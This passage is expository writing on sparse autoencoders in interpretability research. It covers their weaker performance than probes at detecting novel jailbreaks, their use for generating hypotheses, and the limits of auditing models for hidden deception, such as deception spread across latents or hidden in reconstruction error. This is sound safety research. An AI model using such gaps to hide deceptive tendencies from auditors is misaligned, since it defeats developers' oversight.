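Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from SAE reconstructions. These did worse than classifiers trained on the original activations, mainly on new kinds of jailbreak. A reconstruction combines the contributions of all the active latents, so bad labels or a poor choice of latents can't explain the gap. The dictionary had failed to preserve something the classifiers needed on unfamiliar attacks. The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

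Kantamneni and colleagues don't regard their results as a wholesale case against SAEs. They point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve on ordinary classifiers only slightly. A latent that the model uses can classify less accurately than logistic regression because logistic regression combines every coordinate to suit the task. These comparisons are therefore stronger evidence against SAEs as detectors than against the claim that models use SAE latents.

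### Latents as a source of hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the failures and successes of SAEs belong to two different kinds of task. Detecting a concept or steering with it starts from a concept someone has already chosen, and there are many good ways to act on a known concept. They argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows yet which concept matters, because a dictionary supplies a long list of readable candidates.

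One example is a study of why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included topic models and asking a language model for ideas. Similar work on the human ratings used to train chatbots found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

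How much a latent's reliability matters depends on how researchers use it after labelling it. If a latent leads them to hypothesize that headlines about protests, for example, get more clicks, they can mark whether each headline is about protests and test the hypothesis without using the latent again. An unreliable latent then does much less harm than it would in a detector.

Suppose 10% of headlines concern protests and average 120 clicks, while the rest average 100. A latent active on a random half of the protest headlines, and on nothing else, would be a poor detector of protest headlines. But the headlines on which it is active would average 120 clicks and the others about 101, so the search would still find a difference of about 19 clicks, close to the true 20.

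This answers much of the criticism when the claim is about the texts. The final result concerns headlines and readers, so it doesn't matter whether the language model uses a "protest" latent. But checking the label catches only one kind of error. The Italian latent would suggest the hypothesis that researchers' names predict a connection with Italy. The check would reject that hypothesis and, with it, a latent that detects Italian concepts almost perfectly. The check also can't recover a concept that the dictionary never contained.

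Claims about a model need more evidence than a latent that is active when expected. Peng and colleagues say that it is easy to check whether a supposed addition latent is active while the model adds, but the artificial-language experiments showed that a latent can be active at exactly the right moments and have no effect on the output. In the best example Peng and colleagues give, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for "rabbit", and for words that rhyme with "it", active in a model that had just finished the first line of a couplet. This suggested that the model was already planning the rhyme for the second line, and they confirmed it with interventions. In the persona study, researchers likewise used the SAE to find candidates and steering to test them.

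Auditors also have to consider what they missed. Finding one real cause of misbehavior is a discovery even if the dictionary omits nine others, but a developer can't conclude that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive just because no latent is labelled "deception". The tendency may be spread over several latents, lie in the reconstruction error or be represented by a latent whose label refers to fiction.

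Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem. Much safety work involves known concepts, since developers already know they want to detect deception or requests for weapons. Discovering an unknown concept can also lead to work on detecting it. An SAE might first reveal that a toxic persona is involved in misalignment, and the developer could then collect examples and train an ordinary classifier on the activations to detect it.
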